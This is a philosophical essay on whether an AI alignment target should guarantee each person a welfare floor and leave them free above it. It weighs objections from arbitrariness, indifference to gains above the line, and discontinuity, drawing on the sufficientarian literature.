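# The threshold discontinuity objection to sufficientarian AI targets

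## A welfare floor with freedom above it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It requires deciding what a very capable AI should aim at, which engineering cannot settle. One possible aim is to make people's lives go as well as possible, and another is to do what people ask. The hybrid target combines elements of both. An AI with this target guarantees every person a minimum level of welfare, called the floor, and leaves people free to run their own lives above it.

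Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person, which may differ from how admirable or useful the life is. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as health, friendship and autonomy. Welfarism is the view that only people's welfare matters in judging outcomes. It leaves open how to combine the welfare of different people. Some welfarists add it up, while prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is.

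### The trouble with maximising and with deferring

Economists have a formal tool for the first candidate, called a social welfare function. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that this function scores every possible choice by how desirable it is for society, and society adopts the choice with the highest score. The utilitarian version sums everyone's utility with equal weight. Such a function suits machine learning well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) observes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has much the same structure as utilitarianism.

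An AI that maximises welfare would threaten people's self-direction. Suppose it correctly predicts that a man would be happier in another city, with another job and another partner. It then has a reason to bring those changes about, and his refusal counts against them only to the extent that overriding it would lower his welfare. Human benefactors mostly leave such a man alone, because they don't know what is good for him and have other things to do. Neither reason would apply to a far more capable AI.

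An AI that tried to give everyone the best possible life would also never finish. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, write that superintelligence could greatly improve health, lifespan and subjective well-being, and they speak of a "surprisingly high ceiling for growth". If the ceiling is that high, nearly everyone is always far below the best life the AI could arrange, and so always a candidate for improvement. The philosophers Price and Vold ask whether people want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well made that nobody notices them. They have in mind machines that hold people to higher moral standards, not machines that raise welfare, but the loss of autonomy they fear is much the same.

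A welfarist can reply that autonomy is part of welfare. Gabriel notes that the most widespread accounts of well-being include it, and an AI working from such an account would count interference as a loss of welfare. This gives autonomy only limited protection, because the AI would still weigh that loss against the gains from interfering, and a more capable AI could produce larger gains. It would leave people to direct their own lives only when interfering would not increase welfare overall.

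Pure deference removes this danger and brings another. Gabriel distinguishes six things with which an AI might align:

- instructions: what a person tells it to do;
- expressed intentions: what the person means by the instruction;
- revealed preferences: what the person's behaviour shows that she prefers;
- informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed;
- interests or well-being: what is best for her, objectively speaking;
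- values: what the AI morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

An AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences also follows her mistakes. King Midas suffered because he got exactly what he asked for. People also form intentions on bad information, and their behaviour reveals preferences that come from addiction or from caring too little about the future. Gabriel adds a problem from the economist Amartya Sen, which is that preferences adapt, so someone who has known little but misfortune may come to want little. This problem matters most to the case for a floor, because an AI that gives people what they ask for will give least to those who have learned from deprivation to ask for least, and some people in trouble cannot ask at all.

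In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer illustrates both dangers with stories about humans who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve humans. In one story, the humans may only inform the ants. They understand the fungus that is killing the colonies but cannot explain it to the ants, who are helpless against it. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that an ant would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the nest but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. When Conitzer lifts the restrictions, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood physics, and human engineers start accelerating some of them to nearly the speed of light. The analogy assumes an AI that stands to people roughly as people stand to ants, and Conitzer suspects that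 many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. Even so, a more modest AI could abandon people or take them over in similar but less extreme ways.

### What the floor changes

In response, the hybrid target has the AI act without waiting for a request when a life goes badly enough, and wait for one otherwise.

In this example, the welfare scale has no upper limit, and equal steps on it represent equal differences in how well a life goes, no matter whose life it is. The floor is at 50. Ana is at 49, Ben at 51 and Cleo at 81. Ana's shortfall, her distance below the floor, is 1. Ben is 1 above the floor and Cleo is 31 above it.

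Real lives have no such scores, and a defender of floors might object that the scale makes Ana and Ben look more alike than they are. The philosopher Knight answers this objection in *Enough Is Too Much* with the example of a person at 99 when the threshold is 100. The two levels are similar in amount of benefit, even if the threshold matters in some further way. The goods that matter to defenders of thresholds, such as bodily health or length of life, come in degrees, so somebody can fall just short. Knight argues that a theory that ruled out comparing that person with someone who barely has enough, even in principle, would be open to the charge that it relies on ambiguity.

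Suppose the AI can raise Ana's welfare by 1 point, Ben's by 5 or Cleo's by 20, but has time and resources for only one of these. An AI that maximises total welfare helps Cleo. An AI that only defers helps whoever asked, so Ana gets nothing if she is too dispirited to ask. On the strict version of the hybrid, any benefit below the floor outweighs any number of benefits above it, however large. The AI therefore helps Ana first, and it need not wait for her to ask. Once she reaches 50, it stops acting on its own initiative.

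Above the floor, Ben and Cleo can still ask the AI for help. It can teach Ben, treat his illnesses and look for a better job for him, if he wants it to. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals or enforces them. The hybrid target permits consented guidance at every level of welfare.

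Waiting for a request protects self-direction less than it seems to, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to carry out verbatim. Some users treated the AI as an authority figure. People can thus give up a good deal of self-direction by asking, without any uninvited intervention, meaning an action to improve someone's welfare that the person has not asked for or agreed to.

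The hybrid is appealing partly because a floor requires less agreement than a complete theory of the good life. Gabriel thinks that most people accept some core elements of well-being, and that the doctrine of human rights, which has support in several traditions of thought, may extend to nutrition, shelter, health care and education. An AI that secured these would impose less on people who disagree about everything else. But a guaranteed floor needs rights to receive such goods, and Gabriel notes that these have much less support in practice than rights against being harmed.

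### Where the idea comes from

Moral philosophers have proposed floors before. Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough. Its classic statement is Harry Frankfurt's 1987 article, which argued against the idea that economic equality matters in itself. If everyone had enough, Frankfurt wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when she is content with having no more, or when it would be reasonable for her to be. In the 2015 book *On Inequality*, Frankfurt softened the claim slightly, saying that differences in money above that level would be of "no special or deliberate concern".

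Later philosophers, many of them following Paula Casal's 2007 article, separate the positive thesis that getting people to the threshold has special importance from the negative thesis that distribution above it has none. According to Knight, the usual position now is to accept the positive thesis and reject the negative one. The standard view gives strict priority to providing enough, or as close to enough as possible, and lets other distributive goals such as equality apply afterwards. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, points out that the priority need not be strict. A sufficientarian can give extra weight to benefits below the threshold and still let other concerns sometimes prevail.

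Frankfurt was writing about money, and it is a large step from money to welfare. Money is useful as a means to other things, and a person with plenty may have nothing important left to buy. Knight mentions a reading on which Frankfurt recommends enough wealth for broadly utilitarian reasons. That reading is unavailable when the threshold is set in welfare itself, because having more welfare means having a better life. Some later sufficientarians, including Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby, accept this and still set their thresholds in welfare. Others, such as Martha Nussbaum, prefer capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be.

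### Two jobs for one line

In an AI target, the welfare floor determines whose benefits come first when people compete for the AI's help. It also determines when the AI may intervene uninvited in one person's life.

Whom the AI should help first is a separate question from when it may help someone who hasn't asked. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask for the last bed in a hospital that the AI runs. The AI has permission to help either of them, but it still has to choose between them. Now suppose Ana lives alone on an island, with an AI that has more resources than it can use. Nobody competes with her, but the AI still needs a rule about whether to treat her illness before she asks. The permission rule also affects people well above the floor. Cleo may gamble away 30 points of welfare and end up at 51 without interference, but if she loses two more, the AI may step in.

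Distributive ethics has mostly discussed whom to help first. Timmer defines sufficientarianism by the reasons for prioritising benefits below a threshold over benefits above it, and Knight treats it as a ranking of distributive goals. Neither definition covers when a benefactor should stay out of someone's affairs, which philosophers have usually discussed as paternalism. A floor in an AI target is used both to set priorities and to mark where the AI should stop helping unasked, and an argument that succeeds against one use may fail against the other. For example, someone could reject the negative thesis, believe that it would be better for Ben to be at 81 than at 51, and still hold that the AI should wait until Ben asks.

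### The nearest published proposals

The closest formal relative is in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which derives alignment methods that maximise total welfare subject to limits on the harm that any individual or group may suffer. Such a limit is a kind of floor, and it takes precedence over the total, so the system may not increase total welfare by pushing someone below the floor. But the paper measures each person's welfare as the utility that the system produces for that person, compared with a system that chooses between its options at random. An illness that keeps Ana at 49 would therefore not count unless the system's choices affected it. Gains above the floor also still count, because the system maximises total welfare within its limits.

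Other proposals share parts of the hybrid target, but none amounts to it. Gabriel considers combining a person's own direction of the AI with objective constraints, and cites John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. Unlike the hybrid's floor, that constraint protects third parties and not the person herself. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI that supports flourishing on terms that users set, but they propose no floor. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) combines conditions on morally permissible interaction with a requirement that AI systems assist the people they affect in some way, which is a looser demand than a guaranteed level of welfare. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a forum post whose author disclaims professional expertise, would have superintelligent systems optimise how free every human feels, subject to prohibitions on causing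 harm. The hybrid instead treats freedom as a limit on what the AI may do. Satisficing designs, in which an AI seeks enough of something instead of the most, are also related.

### The objection

Timmer's list of common complaints against sufficientarianism includes arbitrariness, indifference and absolutism, and all three arise again when an AI is responsible for the floor. Welfarists' threshold discontinuity objection to the hybrid target has three parts. First, the line is arbitrary, because Ana at 49 and Ben at 51 lead almost equally good lives, yet the AI owes a guaranteed improvement only to Ana. Second, the target ignores gains above the line. If the AI could lift Ben from 51 to 81, the target itself would give it no reason to do so. Third, a tiny change in one person's welfare at the line can reverse the ranking of two outcomes. This violates continuity, which requires that a strict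 preference between outcomes survive sufficiently small changes to either.

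## The person just above the line

Critics who find it arbitrary to put Ana, at 49, ahead of Ben, at 51, may have different objections in mind. One is that nobody can justify the exact level, so a floor of 48 or 53 would be as good as one of 50. Another is that nothing of moral importance changes at 50 or any other level, so no line could justify such a difference in what the AI does. A third is that the AI treats Ben very differently from Ana, although he is almost as badly off.

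Timmer separates the complaint about the level from the complaint about value, because a morally important threshold could exist even if nobody could establish where it is. Casal is making the complaint about value when she finds it strange that people "can suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". Richard Arneson similarly holds that a small change in morally relevant factors should not greatly change what people ought to do.

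Ben's complaint depends on the one about value. *What Do 'Humans' Need?* (Davies 2023) describes two ways to answer it. A defender of thresholds can explain why some arbitrariness is acceptable, or find a point where a small change in someone's circumstances makes a large moral difference. If there is such a point between 49 and 51, the small gap between Ana and Ben matters a great deal morally.

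### Does anything change at the line?

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall argues that sufficiency has no point. The argument concerns sufficientarianism as a view about which outcomes are better. Segall attacks two versions of this view, one of which contains the hybrid's strict rule that benefits below the threshold always come first. Segall leaves aside the difficulty of drawing the line and asks what fundamental value could support the rule. Ending poverty or strengthening democracy can't, Segall argues, because these are good for the sake of something else, such as welfare or equality.

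The rule does not benefit the people it helps more than the alternative would benefit others. Segall borrows the example of a spoonful of caviar that would give a hungry homeless person exactly as much satisfaction as a rich connoisseur. Sufficientarians would still give it to the homeless person. The rule is not meant to make benefactors more compassionate either, since sufficientarians also welcome a poor man escaping poverty by striking gold. Nor does society as a whole need to gain. With a threshold of 20, sufficientarians prefer a pair of people at 21 and 22 to a pair at 19 and 25, even though the second pair has the higher total.

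The rule can even go against the interests of the only person involved. Suppose a patient in a coma is equally likely to be at 19 or 21. One treatment works only if he is at 19, and would raise him to 21. Another works only if he is at 21, and would raise him to 30. The first treatment guarantees he ends at 21, while the second gives him an even chance of 19 or 30. The strict rule requires the first. Segall thinks the second is plausibly in the patient's interest, though a very cautious person might disagree.

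Segall concludes that the rule needs an impersonal value, meaning one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, and prioritarians to the extra importance of benefits to the worse off. Segall considers whether sufficientarians could appeal to virtue, desert, autonomy, priority for the worse off, or fairness. Priority for the worse off doesn't explain the threshold. An appeal to fairness would have to show why duties of fairness end at the threshold, which is the point in dispute. Segall also finds it unclear why autonomy should matter apart from anyone's well-being.

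The dismissal of autonomy is too quick. Davies points out that people value controlling their own lives for its own sake as well as for its results. Segall's own starting list of impersonal values includes freedom, and the article drops it without explanation. A defender of the hybrid could say that the floor marks the level at which a person becomes able to run her own life, so the AI would intervene only below it.

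This would give the floor and the freedom above it a single rationale, but it has two weaknesses. First, agency comes in degrees, as Arneson objected to an earlier proposal of this kind. Davies thinks the step from just lacking a minimum of autonomy to just having it can still be morally large. The second weakness is harder to repair. Some people with significant cognitive disabilities will never form life plans, and Davies argues that they can still have good lives, for instance because they are happy or belong to loving families. An autonomy floor would count them as permanently deprived. The AI would then always have a reason to try to increase their autonomy, even though their level of autonomy has little to do with how well they live.

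Davies therefore turns to people's own attitudes and proposes two thresholds that a small change can take someone across: being content with their situation and finding it intolerable. These fit a welfare floor better, but they also bring back Sen's problem of adaptation, since people can come to tolerate terrible lives.

Sufficientarians could also say that it is good in itself when people have enough, since Segall allows prioritarians to treat their own principle as basic. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, understands sufficientarians as holding that reaching the threshold has a value that does not derive entirely from anything else. But sufficientarians have more to explain than prioritarians, who do not single out any level of welfare.

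Segall's conclusion also doesn't apply to the view that people owe each other enough, because that view is about duties, not the goodness of outcomes. The hybrid's designers could say that the AI has a duty to secure the floor without claiming that outcomes suddenly improve at 50. That would answer Segall's argument but not Ben's complaint, since he can still ask why the AI has this duty to Ana and not to him.

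### A line that nobody discovered

Timmer replies more boldly that a threshold need not exist in nature to belong in a theory of justice. In what Timmer calls natural sufficientarianism, the threshold is a discoverable fact, such as the calorie intake a body needs. Political sufficientarianism instead treats the threshold as part of the best account of what people owe one another, and critics can defeat it only with a better account that has no threshold.

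Timmer argues, in part, that sudden drops in priority are common. In John Rawls's theory of justice, basic liberties take absolute priority over equal opportunity, so anyone whose liberties become secure goes at once from having first claim to waiting until everyone else's are secure too. Rawls's theory produces this drop even though it has no threshold of welfare. This is a good reply to a follower of Rawls, but a poor one to most critics of the hybrid. Timmer concedes that a theory escapes the problem if it measures everything on one scale and sets no threshold on it. Many welfarists hold such a theory, so they can raise the objection without contradicting themselves.

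Under the political reply, the case for the hybrid therefore depends on whether a target with a floor does better overall than one without, even if nothing happens at 50. The obvious competitor is prioritarianism.

In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer also divides a threshold into its level, its value, and its allocative principles. The allocative principles cover how to share benefits between the two sides of the line and among people on the same side, and what to do when these aims conflict. They determine how much an arbitrary level matters, and much of what looks like arbitrariness in the level is an effect of strict priority. Suppose the AI can raise Ana by 1 point or Ben by 5. With strict priority and a floor of 50, it helps Ana. If the floor is lowered to 48, she loses her priority, so the AI would presumably choose the larger benefit to Ben. If benefits below the floor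 merely counted double, the AI would help Ben in both cases, and the choice between 48 and 50 would make no difference here.

The same article defends thresholds with a blurred border. Any threshold divides a scale into ranges, and any division into ranges implies a threshold, so Timmer infers that good reasons for distinguishing ranges are good reasons for having thresholds. The ranges are often enough. After the tsunami of 26 December 2004, nobody needed an exact poverty line to see that many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand lacked food, housing and health care. Timmer suggests treating people in the overlap between the ranges as below the threshold, putting the burden of proof on whoever says they are above it, or leaving the decision to officials.

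The inference from ranges to thresholds doesn't help against prioritarians, who can also explain why the tsunami's victims came first. The victims were very badly off, and prioritarians think helping people matters gradually less as they become better off. Clear cases at the two ends of a scale therefore fit a gradual decline as well as they fit a threshold. Blurring the border also just shifts Ben's complaint to someone else. If the overlap runs from 45 to 55 and the AI treats everyone in it as below the floor, Ben gains a claim, but someone at 56 now just misses out. Timmer accepts that critics can ask where a vague border begins and ends, and answers that public policy should tolerate a limited degree of arbitrariness.

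### Small steps from Ana to Cleo

Ben might try to show that there cannot be a line. If Ana has a claim at 49, surely someone a tenth of a point better off has one too, because a tenth of a point can't make that much difference. The same reasoning applies to the next tenth, and after 320 steps it implies that Cleo has a claim at 81.

Philosophers use the name "continuum fallacy" for two different mistakes in arguments that move along a scale. Timmer uses it for the inference that two categories are not distinct because there is a grey area between them. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, uses it for the mathematical error of assuming that an endless series of ever lower levels must eventually reach any given lower level. But the series 51, 50.5, 50.25 and so on halves its distance from 50 at each step, so it keeps falling without ever reaching 50.

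Broome finds the error in a famous argument by Derek Parfit about population size. Parfit starts from the plausible premise that for any population with good lives, some larger population would be better even though its members were slightly worse off. Repeating this step seems to lead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a large one with excellent lives. Broome replies that welfare in the series may approach a limit well above that of lives barely worth living. The premise can then be true and the conclusion false, even if all the comparisons are precise.

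Ben's argument does not commit this fallacy. His steps are all the same size, and 320 of them cover the 32 points between Ana and Cleo however one looks at it. Broome grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a finite series of slight steps can run from one level to another. The weak point in such arguments is the premise about what each step preserves, and here Broome's diagnosis does apply to Ben. There is a difference between these two claims:

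- At every level, some gain is too small to change a person's claim.
- Some gain is too small to change a person's claim at any level.

Ben needs the second claim. The first is true even of a sharp floor, since Ana can gain half a point and remain below 50, and someone at 49.9 can gain a twentieth of a point and still be below 50. Broome warns that intuition can't reliably tell claims of these two forms apart. Ben's premise may feel compelling only because the first, weaker claim is true.

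Broome also gives an example of a sharp line that the step-by-step argument would seem to rule out. Coins are lined up from heaviest to lightest, and the difference between neighbours is too small for any scale to detect. It seems that if one coin is above the average weight, the next must be too. Yet the first coin is above average and the last is not, so the series must cross the line somewhere, and "above average" is not vague. This helps a defender of the floor only a little, because the average determines where the line falls among the coins, but the defender still has to explain why the floor is at 50. Broome's answer to Parfit also requires no special level of welfare and no sudden jump in value, so it does not support strict priority.

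### Putting the line to a vote

If there is no line to discover, people could choose one. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) observes that writers on sufficientarianism have said remarkably little about how to choose it. Roger Crisp appeals to the compassion of an impartial spectator, and Nicole Hassoun to the judgement of a reasonable, free and caring person. Timmer suggests fair democratic procedures, and Basili and colleagues work out what such a procedure might be.

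Basili and colleagues describe each person by a combination of achievements, each with a finite number of levels. A threshold is a list of acceptable combinations, none of them better than another in every respect, and a person has enough if she matches or exceeds at least one. A society could accept, for example, either good health with basic schooling or fair health with more schooling. Each voter proposes a threshold. The voters' preferences are single-peaked, which means that each voter has one favourite and never prefers a more distant option to one lying between it and the favourite. Basili and colleagues prove that simple majority voting is strategy-proof when the number of voters is odd, meaning that no voter can get a result she likes better by misreporting her favourite.

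Suppose three voters want floors of 40, 50 and 60 on a single scale. Under majority rule, the middle proposal, 50, wins. The voter who wants 60 gains nothing by proposing 90, because 50 is still in the middle. If she proposes 30 instead, the result drops to 40, which she likes less.

The proof covers votes about the line, not reports about welfare. Basili and colleagues assume that anyone can observe and verify people's achievements, but note that welfare levels are private information that someone has to elicit. Once voters have settled on 50, Ben has an obvious reason to tell the AI that he is at 49, and nothing in the voting procedure prevents this. The procedure also leaves out people who cannot vote, including small children and some of the people with cognitive disabilities whom Davies discusses, even though a floor matters a great deal to them.

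If these problems can be solved, Ben has an answer when he asks why the floor is at 50 and not 52. He had an equal say, and most voters did not want it higher. Timmer thinks such an answer settles the matter provisionally, and that applying the threshold is legitimate as long as people can challenge it. That seems right about the level. Societies set a voting age in much the same way, and few people think this wrongs someone who is a day too young. But that person has only a day to wait, while Ben may stay at 51 for the rest of his life. The vote doesn't explain why two points should matter so much. Voters who choose between possible floors have not chosen a floor over a sloping scale of priority, which would take a separate question. A fair procedure makes an arbitrary level legitimate, but it does not show that anything of value changes at that level.

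### A floor as a hedge

Another defence grounds the line in moral uncertainty. A government might take several theories of justice seriously. Libertarianism forbids it to tax some people to benefit others, even to meet basic needs, while sufficientarianism and egalitarianism require such help. One way to act under this uncertainty is to weight how wrong each action would be on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then choose the action with the lowest expected wrongness.

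The calculation favours helping someone who is starving, because leaving her to starve would be a terrible wrong if justice requires help, and that risk outweighs the risk of taxing people wrongly. For someone who is comfortable, the risk of wrongful taxation is greater, since withholding further help would be a much smaller wrong. The threshold lies in between, where the two risks are equal. Timmer reports a related idea from Liam Shields, in which one reason for benefiting people weakens as they get more, another stays constant, and the threshold lies where the two have equal weight.

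This is the best answer to Ben so far. It gives the line a rationale that doesn't depend on any jump in value. The opposing risks are almost equal near the line, so the AI makes at most a small mistake whichever side it puts him on. The argument also suits the hybrid's rule about uninvited intervention, since the risk of wrongful interference can replace the risk of wrongful taxation.

The argument doesn't support strict priority, however. If the case for helping Ana is only slightly stronger than the case for helping Ben, it can't outweigh five times as large a benefit to him, let alone benefits to any number of people like him. The argument also relies partly on the fact that money does less good the more of it a person has, whereas a point of welfare benefits a person equally however well off they are. On a welfare scale, the case for helping has to weaken for some other reason, such as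 the decision-maker giving some credence to prioritarianism. People who assign different probabilities to the theories will also arrive at different lines, and will have to compromise or vote.

### Acting on a blurred line

Timmer is right that a vague threshold need not be a serious fault in a theory, but an AI that has one hospital bed and two patients has to choose between them. How it treats borderline people amounts to a cut-off, even if nobody has written one down. Officials may use their discretion differently from case to case, but an AI used everywhere could apply the same cut-off to millions of people.

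The AI also has to estimate welfare. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which would be impressively accurate for something so hard to measure. It would then place Ana at or above the floor about 37 per cent of the time, and Ben below it equally often. About one time in seven it would make both mistakes and give Ben the claim that belongs to Ana.

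Treating doubtful cases as below the floor, as Timmer suggests, would protect Ana from this, but the policy only suits decisions about priority. When people compete for help, wrongly counting Ben as below the floor gives him priority he should not have. But if the AI is deciding whether to treat his illness without asking, the same mistake leads it to interfere when it should have left him alone, so caution there means treating doubtful cases as above the floor. The AI therefore needs two cut-offs, and Basili and colleagues note that their voting procedure can select more than one threshold. With cut-offs at 55 for priority and 45 for uninvited intervention, Ana and Ben would both have a strong claim to help, and both would have to ask for it.

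## Large gains above the line

Suppose the designers have settled where the line is, treatment has raised Ana to 50, and nobody is still below the line. Ben, at 51, no longer competes with anyone for the AI's help, and raising him to 81 would be a gain thirty times the size of Ana's. The target still gives the AI no reason to do it, and welfarists object to this even if they accept the line's position.

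The objection is to the negative thesis, the claim that distribution above the threshold has no importance. Timmer notes that sufficientarians can mean it as a priority rule, under which benefits below the threshold always come first, or as a claim that justice sets no standard for distributing benefits above the threshold. Only the claim about justice affects Ben, because nobody is below the threshold. Under that claim, his 30 points might still be well worth having even though nobody owes them to him.

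### A hospital with gifts to hand out

In a 2007 article, Casal tests the negative thesis on a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. In the passage that Timmer quotes, the hospital receives a "fantastic donation" of spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best in world cinema, and its administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal calls this unfair. But every patient had enough both before and after the donation, so a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis seems unable to agree.

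Part of the unfairness comes from the administrators' arbitrary choice. If the gifts were indivisible and a lottery decided who got them, fewer people would object, although the outcome might be the same. A sufficientarian can condemn favouritism by officials without caring about the resulting distribution. Welfarists would have a stronger example if the administrators locked the gifts in the basement. Then no patient would be worse off than another and no official would have favoured anyone, but the patients would have lost something for no reason. Unlike Casal's hospital case, which is about how to share gains, this one is about whether gains count at all.

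Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's moderate conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, quotes Casal's complaint that Frankfurt never established that unequal shares stop mattering once everyone has enough. Showing that having enough matters a great deal does not establish this.

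Arneson objects that "good enough" is not good enough. One target is Nussbaum's theory, which requires a decent political order to secure a threshold level of ten central capabilities for every citizen. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) quotes Arneson's doubt that any level, even "a broad thick line", could mark the point at which a person has enough. Arneson makes the same objection to a threshold for autonomy when he replies to Arthur Ripstein that agency comes in degrees.

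A woman who can read a ballot paper and a tenancy agreement, for example, may have enough education to run her own life. If she could also read her medical records and the law on evictions, she would run it better, and the extra skill would be valuable for the same reason as the basic one. Casal objects that the negative thesis leaves out another value, fairness. Arneson's objection is more fundamental, because it implies that gains above the threshold matter for the same reason as the threshold itself. In *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable*, Arneson suggests that a welfarist egalitarianism descended from Mill's utilitarianism is more attractive than a rival in the tradition of Rousseau and Kant.

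### How high to put the floor

The designers could respond by raising the floor until no serious gain lies above it. Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, explains why critics think this replaces one problem with another. If the threshold is low, such as having basic needs met, the view gives no weight to the difference between the super-rich and people who barely reach it. If the threshold is high, such as full contentment, mild discontent counts as a deficiency alongside hunger, and the view understates how urgent hunger is.

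A high floor has another drawback for the hybrid, which lets the AI act uninvited on behalf of anyone below the floor. With the floor at 80, nearly all of Ben's possible gain falls below the line, so the AI must pursue it, but it may also rearrange his life without asking him until he reaches 80. Of the three people in the example, only Cleo, at 81, would still run her own life, and she would lose that too if the floor were slightly higher. A floor high enough to include every gain that matters would turn the hybrid into the maximiser it was meant to replace.

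The designers can avoid part of this problem by setting separate cut-offs, at 80 for priority and at 50 for uninvited intervention. They can also keep hunger ahead of discontent by giving benefits below the priority line more weight the worse off the recipient is. But someone at 80 could still gain a great deal, so the charge of indifference would apply again at that higher level. Shields avoids it by giving up the negative thesis and holding that reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but still apply above it.

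### What a very capable AI changes

Philosophers have often tested the negative thesis on small gains. In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, fine wine can go to either ten rich people or 10,000 super-rich people, and each recipient gains 2 points. It is hard to care much who gets the wine. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* objects that such isolated examples mislead, because trivial benefits add up to significant ones.

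Even a single benefit from a very capable AI could be large. It might give people above the floor another sixty healthy years, or end chronic pain they have learned to live with. Intuitions about wine are a poor guide to whether such benefits matter.

Such an AI would also face the question far more often. A government with limited funds may never finish bringing everyone up to the floor, so it can put off deciding what to do next. A very capable AI might finish, and from then on, apart from keeping people at the floor, nearly every choice it made would affect people who already had enough. A target that gave no guidance about those people would leave most of the AI's conduct undecided.

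Crisp also asks whether the level that counts as enough would be higher if the universe contained trillions of beings whose lives go far better than anyone's on Earth. He finds this hard to answer, but suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being, and "plausibly more than enough". People in rich countries can now expect to live about that long, so the intuition may reflect how much life people are used to getting. An AI that could double that lifespan would test whether it does.

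### Where compassion stops

Crisp reaches the threshold through an objection to prioritarianism. One example uses weights that fall steadily as people become better off. Relieving the pain of ten people, which raises each person's welfare from 1 to 51, has a value of 37,750. Giving chocolates to 15,000 people, which raises each from 98 to 99, has a value of 45,000, so the chocolates take priority. A prioritarian could prevent this by giving less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are better off. But in Crisp's Beverly Hills example, the same adjustment could put wine for ten rich people ahead of wine for 10,000 super-rich people, which Crisp finds "somewhat absurd". Crisp concludes that above a certain level, being worse off than others gives a person no priority.

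Crisp explains why priority ends by adapting Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator. A purely benevolent spectator would count equal gains equally, as utilitarians do, but a compassionate one gives extra weight to people who are badly off until their lives are sufficiently good. Crisp's principle therefore gives absolute priority to nontrivial benefits below that point, and no priority to anyone above it.

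Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, suspects that readers of the Beverly Hills case confuse money with welfare. They may imagine one star who earns $20 million a film and another who earns $1 million, and assume that both have all the money they could use. They then see no reason to favour the poorer star because they think the two are equally well off. But Crisp's numbers represent welfare, so the merely rich have worse lives than the super-rich. This matters for the hybrid because its floor is also a level of welfare.

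Another difficulty is that people also feel compassion for those with good lives, such as when they lose someone they love. Temkin lets Crisp use the word in a narrower sense. In a reply to Temkin, Crisp (2003) explains that the spectator has a "theorized" compassion that "tracks" just claims. This protects the argument from everyday counterexamples but makes it less informative. In the original article, Crisp declined to make justice the spectator's virtue because the dispute is about what justice requires. If compassion follows just claims, the same problem returns, since nobody can tell where compassion stops without already knowing where just claims stop.

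Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make Ben's gain worthless. Crisp imagines someone far above the threshold with a severe headache, and says that the spectator would want to relieve it out of benevolence, though not compassion. Crisp also calls utilitarianism a plausible view of what should happen above the threshold. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, similarly describes sufficiency as a doctrine about giving the badly off at least some priority over the well off, which leaves room for gains to the well off to count.

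Crisp denies that Ben's gain could ever outweigh a nontrivial benefit to someone below the line. In Crisp's example, the threshold is 25, and raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp admits that this looks implausible, but answers that there is something special to be said for helping the worst-off person. When nobody is below the floor, however, a follower of Crisp can agree with welfarists that it would be better for the AI to raise Ben to 81. If the designers added Crisp's utilitarianism to the target, they would answer the charge of indifference but leave people less free, because an AI that maximised welfare above the line would have the same reasons to rearrange Ben's life as an AI with no floor.

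### Numbers without contents

Nielsen defends the negative thesis in a harder case, adapted from Shields. In a society of six people where the threshold is 5, everyone could be at 5, or five people could be at 1,000 and the sixth at 5. Moving from the first outcome to the second would harm nobody, yet a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis cannot rank the second higher, and Nielsen thinks there is nothing wrong with that.

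Nielsen's reason is that the numbers obscure what they stand for. A person at 5 has a stable income, decent housing, good health, an autonomous life, and children with good prospects. It is easy to imagine a person at 1,000 with two hundred times as much money, but critics of sufficiency rarely think money is what ultimately matters. Nielsen argues that two hundred times the welfare that comes from all those goods is "simply meaningless", and calls it an illusion of numbers to treat 1,000 as meaningful without saying what a life at that level contains.

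This reply depends on a view about which values matter to justice. Nielsen's sufficientarians care about removing deficiencies, including hunger, illness, oppression and discrimination. Their aim is satiable, meaning that it can be fully achieved for a person. For example, someone who is not oppressed at all cannot become less oppressed. For the reply to support a general threshold, autonomy, basic capability and reasonable contentment must also be satiable, and Arneson's point about degrees of agency challenges that claim for the first two.

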